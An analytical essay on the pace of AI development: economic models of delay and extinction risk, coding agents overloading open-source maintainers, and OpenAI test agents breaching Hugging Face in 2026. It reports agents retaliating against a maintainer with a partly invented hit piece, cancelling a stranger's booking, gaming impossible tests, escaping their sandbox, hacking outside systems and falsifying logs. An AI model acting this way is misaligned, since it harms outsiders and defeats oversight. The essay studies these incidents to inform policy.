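### Firms that bear part of the damage

A private firm uses the same equation as society, but compares L with only the damage it would bear itself. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrations, a firm's own damage is the square root of the damage to society, so a firm in a sector with a damage figure of 5 counts only 2.24. When L is 2.4, every firm adopts, although only 35% of sectors should.

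Firms may also adopt AI uses in the wrong order. AI that fills social media with disinformation could be a disaster for democracy but profitable for the platforms, so they might adopt one of the most harmful uses first.

A tax can correct a firm's decision if it equals the expected damage that the firm leaves to others. For the sector with a damage figure of 5, and with slow growth, the tax would take about half of what it produces with the new technology. The government would need a good estimate of the damage in each sector to set these rates. A single rate for everyone is simpler, and delays adoption generally, but it can't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a "regulatory sandbox", which here means that low-damage sectors may adopt freely while the others must wait until a set date. (The word has nothing to do with the closed environments that confine an agent's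 code.)

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that rules applied after harm occurs, especially legal liability, do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Under liability, the government doesn't have to predict which uses will go wrong. Liability works less well when victims can't tell which agent harmed them, or when the damage is more than the firm can pay.

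### The adaptive-limit argument

A simpler argument for slowing down, debated on internet forums since 2023, leaves disasters out. It goes like this:

1. There is a maximum rate at which an economy can adapt to new technology.
2. Technology that arrives faster than this brings no extra benefit.
3. It does bring extra costs, such as unemployment and fraud.
4. AI is arriving faster than this.

Therefore, AI should slow down.

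One version estimated that adjusting to the first ChatGPT would take five to ten years, because degrees, careers and government projects take about that long. It concluded that OpenAI could have delayed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until between 2028 and 2033 without any loss to society.

The first premise is reasonable if it means that adjustment takes time. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, agrees that AI already moves too fast for institutions. But there is probably no single limit on how fast institutions can adjust. A software firm can change its tools in a week, while a school system may need years to rewrite its exams.

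The second premise is much weaker. A programmer can benefit from a better coding agent on the day it comes out, whatever the rest of the economy is doing. Companies also don't have to adapt to each model before they start on the next. A firm that adopts its first agent in late 2026 can skip all the earlier ones, much as countries with few landlines went straight to mobile phones. An early release might save money, since fewer firms would have built their procedures around the weaker version.

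The argument can work without this premise. Faster progress might always bring some extra benefit while the costs of adjustment rise more steeply. Retraining 1% of workers in a year is manageable, but retraining 10% might overwhelm colleges and employment offices. At some speed, going any faster adds more to these costs than to the benefits. Leicht's description of pacing as "flattening the curve" fits this version well. It supports a slower pace without implying that people would have lost nothing by not having GPT-4. But it still requires evidence that AI has passed that speed, and the fourth premise is only an assertion that it has.

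### Evidence from jobs

Unemployment is one of the costs in the third premise, so the effect of AI on jobs is a natural test. The clearest warning sign is the fall in employment among early-career workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since generative AI became widespread. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

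*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no significant effect on earnings or hours in eleven Danish occupations exposed to AI. Both results can be right, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay of its current employees. The American decline may also have other causes, such as higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology, though comparing occupations controls for some of these. Both studies predate the much stronger agents of late 2026.

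Goldman Sachs has more recent counts, reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* in December 2026. From May 2023 to October 2026, companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI, or about 5,000 a month. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. It thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

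Subtracting one figure from the other gives a gain of 111,000 jobs, but that number is unreliable because the losses depend on what companies choose to blame, and a company may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. The count also excludes vacancies that companies never advertised, and beginners would suffer most from those. The people who gain are mostly not the people who lose, since a laid-off graphic designer can't easily become an electrician at a data centre in another state.

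These figures are consistent with most people adjusting while young workers in a few occupations bear much of the harm. They don't show that change is outpacing the economy's ability to adapt. Slower adoption might help those workers, but so might retraining or wage subsidies, which wouldn't delay the technology for everyone else.

### Income and lives lost to delay

Delay also harms people by lowering their incomes, which matters most to those who are poor. In one forecast that Acemoglu and Lensman use, AI and other automation could add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to yearly growth in the United States. Suppose the true figure is 1.8 points and the extra growth starts a year late. Average income is then about 1.8% lower in every later year, so someone who would have earned $50,000 loses about $900 a year.

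In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The rule is to keep using the AI as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk is larger than the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. He puts that value at about 6 for the average American. The ratio here is 10, so people should start using the AI. If the yearly risk were 2%, the ratio would be 5, and they should shut it down at once.

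How long they should continue depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, they should run the AI for 40 years. They would end up 55 times richer but would have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under the more cautious and quite standard assumption that each doubling is worth half as much as the last, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a total risk of 4%.

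The case for developing AI quickly is much stronger if it lengthens lives than if it only makes people richer. In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk at the start. On the cautious assumption, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth, and infinite consumption would raise this only to 7.1%. But if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived to 200 on average instead of 100, they should accept up to 29%.

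Jones leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. He also counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and admits that many would disagree. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in his code, and the new results show that some pauses are worthwhile.

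In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues against long delays. Every day 170,000 people die, or about 62 million a year. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal without treatment.

In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, it keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. Launching it therefore raises average remaining life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

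The 97% compares launching now with never launching. When waiting makes the launch safer, the sum changes. People should then wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If safety work cuts it by 10% a year, the best wait is a little over nine years, and the launch still carries a 19% risk. If safety work halves the risk every year, the best wait is just under four years, with a 3% risk at the end. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, waiting isn't worth it at all. As in the first example, time is valuable only for what people do with it.

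Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a powerful system exists, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore recommends moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before full use. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project disagrees about the length of the pause, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. They disagree partly about how quickly safety improves and partly about how much risk to accept, since under Bostrom's formula a launch with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone can be acceptable.

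In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, readers attacked that willingness to gamble. Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are alive now, and gives no weight to most people's wish that humanity should continue. It also leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Bostrom replied that he was working out the consequences of one moral view, which he wouldn't endorse as the whole truth. In the introduction to the forum version, he sensibly advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, but people are bound to quote a figure like 97% without that caveat.

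Another critic asked why medicine should wait for superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing by other means would justify a slower approach, and said that less general AI might speed up that progress. So the benefits of agents again have to be compared with those of simpler or more supervised systems. If a research tool that waits for a scientist's approval finds a drug nearly as soon as an unsupervised agent would, requiring approval would cause few additional deaths. An agent that reschedules dental appointments saves hardly any lives itself, although its sales may help pay for research that saves more.

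### Whether restraint stores up a jump

Delay could also make the eventual change more dangerous. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents were weak mainly because few people had tried to improve them. The underlying language models kept getting better, so the unused potential was growing, and once investment arrived, developers would make the easy improvements in a rush. He thought it was safer to make some of them early, while the models were still fairly weak. He also considered agents built from language models a comparatively safe kind of AI, because people can read the steps they take.

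Bostrom describes a broader version, usually called an overhang. If a pause stops the release of new AI but computer chips and algorithms keep improving, several years of progress may arrive at once when the pause ends, and people will have had no practice with the intermediate systems. Acemoglu and Lensman's model leaves out this danger, because in it a sector that switches late suffers no extra disruption when the new technology is far more powerful.

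The size of the jump depends on what the restraint covers. A three-year ban on selling agents, with no limit on training the models inside them, would let nearly three years of improvement build up. A limit on training would reduce that buildup, though better chips would still accumulate. Pacing should lead to a smaller jump than a full stop, since new systems would keep arriving in smaller steps.

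Christiano's argument has weakened since he made it. By late 2026, companies had invested heavily in agents, and many of the easy improvements he had in mind must be gone. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face can support either side. It gave people an early warning from systems that were not powerful enough to do worse, which is what Christiano hoped for. But it harmed an outsider, and the warning is useful only if developers take the time to act on it.

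Some supporters of fast development now favour pacing for their own reasons. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This could be true if a serious accident might lead a government to ban agents for years, because a few months of extra testing could prevent a much longer delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rushing carries a 10% chance of an accident followed by a five-year ban. The expected delay is six months. Three months of testing would then bring agents into use sooner on average if it cut the chance of an accident by more than half.

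*Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) adds a commercial reason for the leading AI companies to support slower progress, which would give them time to reduce the overhangs that advances in their own models have created. Thompson allows that their support may be sincere. But a pace that suits these companies may still be too fast for people who bear the damage, or too slow for people who need the medicine.

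## Coding agents and the people who must review their work

Programmers who review other people's code were among the first outsiders to be burdened by the speed of agents. Much of the software that companies depend on is open source, meaning anyone can read the code and propose a change, called a pull request. A maintainer, often a volunteer, reviews each pull request and decides whether to merge it into the project. Writing a pull request or a bug report used to take long enough that few people sent many. An agent can produce one in minutes, but the maintainer may still need hours to check whether it is right.

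### curl and its bug reports

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet. It runs on more than 30 billion devices, according to the security company AISLE (2026). From 2019 the project had a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting security flaws, and reporters earned over $100,000 for 87 confirmed ones. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, explains why he and his team closed it at the end of January 2026. Daniel Stenberg founded curl and still leads it. In earlier years more than 15% of reports had described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. The team went from reading fewer than seven reports for each real flaw to reading more than twenty.

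Many of the bad reports were AI output that nobody had checked. One example in Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), named a function that did not exist and described a crash that never happened. A maintainer has to look for the function and try to reproduce the crash before rejecting such a report. Stenberg also blamed people who exaggerated small faults and argued about them at length without helping to fix them.

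The project briefly took reports through GitHub, the site that hosts its code, then returned to its old reporting platform, HackerOne, on 1 March, still without paying for reports. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the reports had become both better and more numerous. According to daily.dev's summary, the volume had doubled again, nearly every report showed signs of AI, and the share of real vulnerabilities was back to about 15%.

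The reports have improved, but the team's workload has not fallen. The team received about ten a day during one week in October, according to Stenberg's weekly note of 24 October 2026. Each takes hours or days to assess, and good reports take longer than bad ones. At only three hours each, ten a day would keep nearly four people busy full-time. Some are duplicates, because several people run the same tools on the same code.

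People who dislike AI often tell Stenberg to ignore these reports. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg says that the flaws are real and that leaving them unfixed would endanger curl's users. Accurate reports may be well worth the trouble to society, but the maintainers still do most of the work, and invented reports only waste their time.

### OpenClaw and the attack on a matplotlib volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent named MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh had closed the agent's pull request to make the library faster, because matplotlib requires a person who understands the change to be involved in any new code. The agent then researched him online and wrote the post, which ran to about 1,100 words and accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy.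 Shambaugh's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), reprinted by the AI Incident Database, says some of the post's details were invented. The agent later apologised and continued sending code to other projects.

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. *Agents Unleashed* describes it as a personal agent for jobs such as managing calendars and summarising emails. A user runs it on a computer, connects it to a language model and instructs it through a messaging app. Earlier agent tools required some programming, but anyone who can type a WhatsApp message can use OpenClaw, as the United Nations University article *the lobster in the machine* points out. A text file called SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, and the agent can edit the file. The agent can also set itself reminders, so it keeps working when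 nobody is giving it instructions. No company can switch off all the copies, though China has since limited the software's use.

An agent can harm a stranger even while running an errand for its user. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted an OpenClaw agent that had found a flaw in an Australian gym's booking site. The agent tested the flaw by cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of a waiting list. It then told its user that they had moved up from fourth to third.

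MJ Rathbun's operator left the agent running for six days after the attack, then came forward anonymously. They called the agent a social experiment in contributing to scientific software and said they had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand. When the agent mentioned comments on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Its SOUL.md file included instructions not to back down when it was right, but also not to be an "asshole". In a later post, reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person posed as an agent.

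These are one man's estimates, and they depend partly on an unverifiable account. The agent's activity log gives them some support. Shambaugh found that the agent published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which it worked day and night. Even by the operator's own account, a person had decided that nobody would check what the agent said to strangers.

The operator had run the agent in a sandbox with its own accounts to keep their personal data from leaking. The sandbox did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still post to the public internet. Shambaugh wrote in his second post that about a quarter of the comments he saw online supported the agent. He also had to spend hours that day writing a reply.

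All this was for code that matplotlib did not need. Shambaugh had reserved the task for new programmers to learn on, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to merge.

### Code written and software released

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much review work agents create in ordinary work, which neither episode shows. It studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, with colleagues whose use had not changed as a control group.

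Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The developers' own use of AI explains an increase by a factor of about 1.46, but we can't tell from the study how much of the rest AI caused. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. This is fairly good evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but reversals reflect only the faults that somebody notices soon.

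Over the same period, the number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total also grew, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

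The company that wanted the extra code also pays these reviewers, so it bears much of the cost itself. Any defects they miss would also harm its customers. Open-source maintainers are worse off, because the contributor's employer gets the credit or the finished feature and pays nothing towards the review.

Whether anyone needs the extra code is a separate question. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

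| Stage | What it counts | Output with AI, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Text of the program | 17.3 |
| Commits | Saved sets of changes | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | Changes sent for review | 2.5 |
| Projects | Separate projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | Versions made ready for users | 1.3 |

So 180% more commits led to only 30% more releases. Agents that work alone can't release software directly, and Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, notes that the study therefore has no release estimate for them. Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the human work between the stages. They estimate that the "elasticity of substitution" between code from one stage and human effort at the next is 0.25, which means that more of one does little to replace the other. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

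Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here Y is finished output, X is incoming code and H is human effort, and all three start at 1. The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If the code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not, and a growing share had hardly any users. This suggests that people had little need for many of them. But good apps may take time to gain users, and the data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where a small tool can save a lot of work.

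*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures how often someone other than the author reviewed a pull request in open-source AI projects across 224 organisations. The rate was about 80% for pull requests with no trace of AI, and typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with one. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people probably account for it. People who run fleets of agents were already getting less review than others in early 2024, before agents, when their rate was about 50%. It later fell below 30%.

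### Zechner's case for the bottleneck

Mario Zechner, who created Pi, the framework that OpenClaw uses, thinks the slowness of people has been protecting software. Willison (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, quotes his argument from March 2026. People and agents both make mistakes, but a person can't write 20,000 lines in a few hours, which limits how many mistakes they can add in a day. People also find badly built code painful to work with, so they have a reason to repair it. With a team of agents, small faults accumulate in code that nobody has read, and the developer notices only when the code has become very hard to fix.

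Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents write 20,000 lines of code a day with one fault in every 500 lines. If a reviewer can find five of the 40 new faults each day, 35 remain. If the agents made a quarter as many faults, five a day would still remain. Better models help, but undetected faults will keep accumulating until agents produce code more slowly or review gets faster.

Zechner recommends a daily limit on generated code, based on how much the developer can review. He would also write the overall design of a system by hand, and take time to ask whether anyone needs a feature. Willison agrees that agents let code outgrow people's understanding of it, but is not convinced that writing by hand is the best remedy.

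The company that He and colleagues studied produced far more changes than its reviewers could handle, yet the share later reversed did not rise. This counts against the strongest version of Zechner's warning, though it may be too early to tell, since Zechner expects the trouble to stay hidden for some time. A limit on output also delays good changes, including security fixes, and developers have much less reason to adopt one when their code goes to someone else's project.

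### When an agent should wait

*Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping an agent only at important decisions, whereas a daily limit treats every line of code alike. The paper distinguishes speed, which is output per unit of time, from pace, which is how that speed is spread over time. An agent might work at full speed for an hour and then wait for a person before going further.

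In the main example from Reichel and colleagues, an agent picks an outside code library and builds several components and tests on it. A developer who reviews the finished work can still object to the library, but changing it would mean redoing much of the rest. The researchers suggest that the agent could pause before carrying out such a decision, hold back the next stage until someone has reviewed the last one, or present its partial results at a more useful moment. Stopping too early is also a mistake, because the developer may not yet know enough to choose. For less consequential work, people can watch while the agent continues, or check it afterwards.

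They want teams to weigh human attention, development time and rework. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has picked the wrong library, and that a developer would spot this in half an hour. Correcting the mistake takes one hour now or 20 hours later. Waiting for the developer saves an average of 1.9 hours of rework (10% of 19 hours), which is more than the half hour it takes, so the agent should wait. If the agent is choosing the name of a button, which takes a minute to change at any time, it should carry on.

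Nobody has tested the proposal yet. It draws on 20 publications about slow software development, most of which assume that people write the code themselves. Reichel and colleagues plan to compare pauses with continuous monitoring and with review at the end.

Their list of costs also fits a team working on its own software better than it fits an agent that contacts strangers. MJ Rathbun's operator had no work to redo if the blog post was false, so by a calculation like the one above, the operator should have let the agent continue. To protect outsiders, the agent would also have to wait before publishing anything about a person or sending work to people who had not asked for it.

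### Project rules and the evidence for them

Maintainers have tried several rules of their own. Most of the evidence comes from curl, some of it through LWN's report of a talk by Stenberg. LWN is a news site about Linux and open-source software.

| Rule | Project | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters must say whether they used AI | curl | Three or four complied, then people stopped admitting it |
| Bans for AI reports | curl | People could open a new account the next day |
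| Public ridicule | curl | Helped somewhat, but not enough |
| No payment for reports | curl | Far fewer invented reports, but more reports overall |
| A person must understand the code | matplotlib | Gave a clear reason to decline, and an agent retaliated |
| Two open pull requests per person | curl | Too recent to judge |

Ending bounty payments looks like the most successful measure, but the reports may have become more accurate because AI models improved over the same months. Stenberg also found that Ruby, Node and Rails, which paid bounties too, had no meaningful increase in reports over the previous year, so money alone can't explain why curl received so many.

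Rules about AI use depend on contributors telling the truth or on maintainers recognising AI text. Matplotlib's rule worked against MJ Rathbun because the agent openly identified itself as an AI. curl's limit of two open pull requests, from October 2026, avoids this problem because it applies whether or not the contributor uses AI. It would mainly affect the very active contributors whose work, according to *Comprehension Audits*, gets the least review, though some of them might open extra accounts to get around it.

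curl also runs about 200 automated checks on a pull request before a person spends time on it. In January Stenberg thought that these had kept poor pull requests from becoming a problem. By October he was seeing a steep rise in AI-assisted ones, including some that he suspected their senders did not understand. curl's disclosure policy now asks people to explain problems briefly in their own voice rather than paste in long AI-generated explanations.

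Charging a small fee for each report would make senders pay for some of the work they cause, much like the tax in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Stenberg rejected the idea for now because handling international payments and refunds would create more work, and a fee would stop some people from reporting real flaws.

### Real bugs and long backlogs

Defenders of coding agents can point to the flaws that agents find. AISLE reports that its AI tool found six flaws in curl, including the oldest on record, and that a single curl release in 2026 fixed or disclosed a record 18. AISLE sells the tool, but Stenberg, who doesn't sell one, also says that AI is great at finding bugs, and his project uses AI to review its own code. Criminals can use the same tools to find flaws that nobody has reported yet. A ban on all AI-generated reports could therefore leave users less safe.

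Agents may also help with work that people have put off. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of bug-fixing pull requests grew faster than the number of pull requests overall. Some may have fixed old bugs and others new ones that AI had introduced, but the data can't separate the two. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), a study of open-source projects that adopted AI, found no evidence of a broad decline in code quality.

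How much work a report creates for maintainers depends on what comes with it. Most reports sent to curl contain no fix. Anthropic offers a service that scans open-source projects on its own computers, and a curl maintainer signed the project up in October. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the email that the service sent the team on 5 November, which listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities with code to reproduce them and, in many cases, a suggested fix. Anthropic's own analysis rated 44 of them low severity. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the team had not examined 13 days later.

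## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. Unlike a maintainer who can turn down a bad pull request, Hugging Face could not refuse the agents.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model will need when it is released, and it ran this one with fewer safeguards than its products have. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

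Some of the tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and found a way to exchange messages on an unauthorised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a figure OpenAI confirmed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

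Most of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board, and some unauthorised internet access |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an incident and makes repairs, which also clear the board |
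| 8 July | Tests are running again, and agents set up a new board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face login details that users had left exposed online |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it makes the link to Hugging Face |
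| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But the reasoning they wrote before acting shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it, and they apparently went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about that scorer. Hugging Face's own investigation had suggested that they wanted the answers, but METR found that this was a lesser motive. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

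Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% joined in. A few refused, and one agent described the attack in its reasoning as "clearly unethical".

The evidence for the motive is weaker than the evidence for the scale. METR's team had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it relied on AI models to read most of them. Agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts, though the false entries METR found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI also chose the dates, agreed the seven questions in advance, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. It matters more that METR was not allowed to examine some subjects,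 including OpenAI's safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training.

### Who was harmed and who paid

Hugging Face's first announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with the public models on its site. The company later said that they had accessed five customer datasets, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents got into accounts at four other online services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). OpenAI's August account also describes an intrusion into a customer's application running on Modal, a cloud computing company.

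The known loss of data was small. The greater burden on Hugging Face was probably the work of finding the intruders, tracing what they had touched and replacing the stolen credentials. Its chief executive called for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The request was for future protection, so we can infer little from it about what the attack cost.

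OpenAI paid for its own repairs and gave METR about $400,000 in computing credits for the investigation, but no fee. OpenAI also reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a figure. Unlike OpenAI, Hugging Face did not choose to run the test, so its costs are an externality.

The harm came from a test meant to make later releases safer, not from a company releasing an agent too soon, which is the usual picture of haste. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announces a joint demand by 15 states, wrongly describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model. A rule that only delayed releases would not have covered the test, and could make such accidents more likely if companies used the extra time to run more tests under the same conditions.

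### Medicare and the Philadelphia police

Two other incidents affected public bodies. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

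In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, so it probably wasted little time. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reported that the police were angrier about the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the tip. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

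In both cases the late notice may have mattered more than the intrusion. A health agency that learns of a breach three months later has lost time it could have used to close the security gap or check whose records were at risk. The Philadelphia case is also weak evidence against building new models hastily, because Haiku 4.5 was a small model that had been on sale since October 2025. Anthropic might have avoided the false tip by cutting off internet access during tests, whatever the pace of its research.

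### Was haste the cause?

California has made the strongest public case that hasty development led to the breach. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, blames an internal culture at OpenAI that puts growth and "rapid model development" ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak for the models it was developing.

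The dates give this some support. OpenAI's security team opened an incident on 5 July, and the tests were running again by 8 July. By OpenAI's account, the people handling the incident did not yet understand that agents had been communicating. A company in less of a hurry might have kept the tests paused until it knew what had caused the outage.

OpenAI also failed to use tools it already had. It was running monitors that read a model's reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The July versions might have done worse, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. Still, OpenAI seems to have left them off to save money or effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no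 lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's safety monitoring at 20%. An overhead that large gives a company good reason to leave some work unmonitored if the harm will fall on others.

None of this proves that anyone skipped a check to meet a deadline. The only reason OpenAI's account gives for the quick restart is that the company had made repairs. Three other explanations don't require haste.

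The agents were poorly contained. OpenAI had tested their sandbox, but it had flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI later found that the tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran the same kind of test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. This suggests the setup mattered a great deal. An unhurried company that tested the same model in the same setup could have had the same accident.

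During a training run that contributed to the experimental model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behaviour. They also sent each other unauthorised messages more often. The agents had learned to keep going when a task was impossible, and OpenAI now plans to reward them for stopping or asking for help. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

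That pattern is hard to interpret because all the major companies are also racing one another. An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell, is a better comparison. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes how an agent in one of the institute's security tests invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project. Pressure to beat a rival to market can't have directly caused this. But the institute tests models that competing companies have trained, so haste during training could still have contributed.

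**Ordinary negligence.** One team at OpenAI saw warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know what those signs meant. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Organisations of every kind, including those that move slowly, fail to pass on warnings. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

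These explanations are compatible. Training made the agents persistent, the test environment failed to contain them, and a missed warning gave them time. Haste could have caused all three, but the evidence for it is mostly circumstantial, while OpenAI admits the more specific failures. More time alone would not have been enough. Six weeks passed between the first warning and the July tests, but OpenAI learned little in that time, as with the year's wait without testing in the earlier example.

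### The word "rogue" and California's lawsuit

Many headlines described the agents as having gone "rogue". Glyn Moody objects in Techdirt that the word treats software as a person and hides more important issues. California makes a similar objection on legal grounds, arguing that talk of rogue systems evokes science fiction, when the attack was "entirely foreseeable" from OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

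The objection to the word "rogue" has merit. An employee who goes rogue takes on much of the blame, but an agent can't pay damages or go to prison, so calling it rogue leaves the blame with nobody. The word also suggests a sudden change of character, whereas OpenAI's own data show that the behaviour grew during training. But people still need to distinguish this attack from one that a human ordered, and "unauthorised" does that without suggesting that the company was a bystander.

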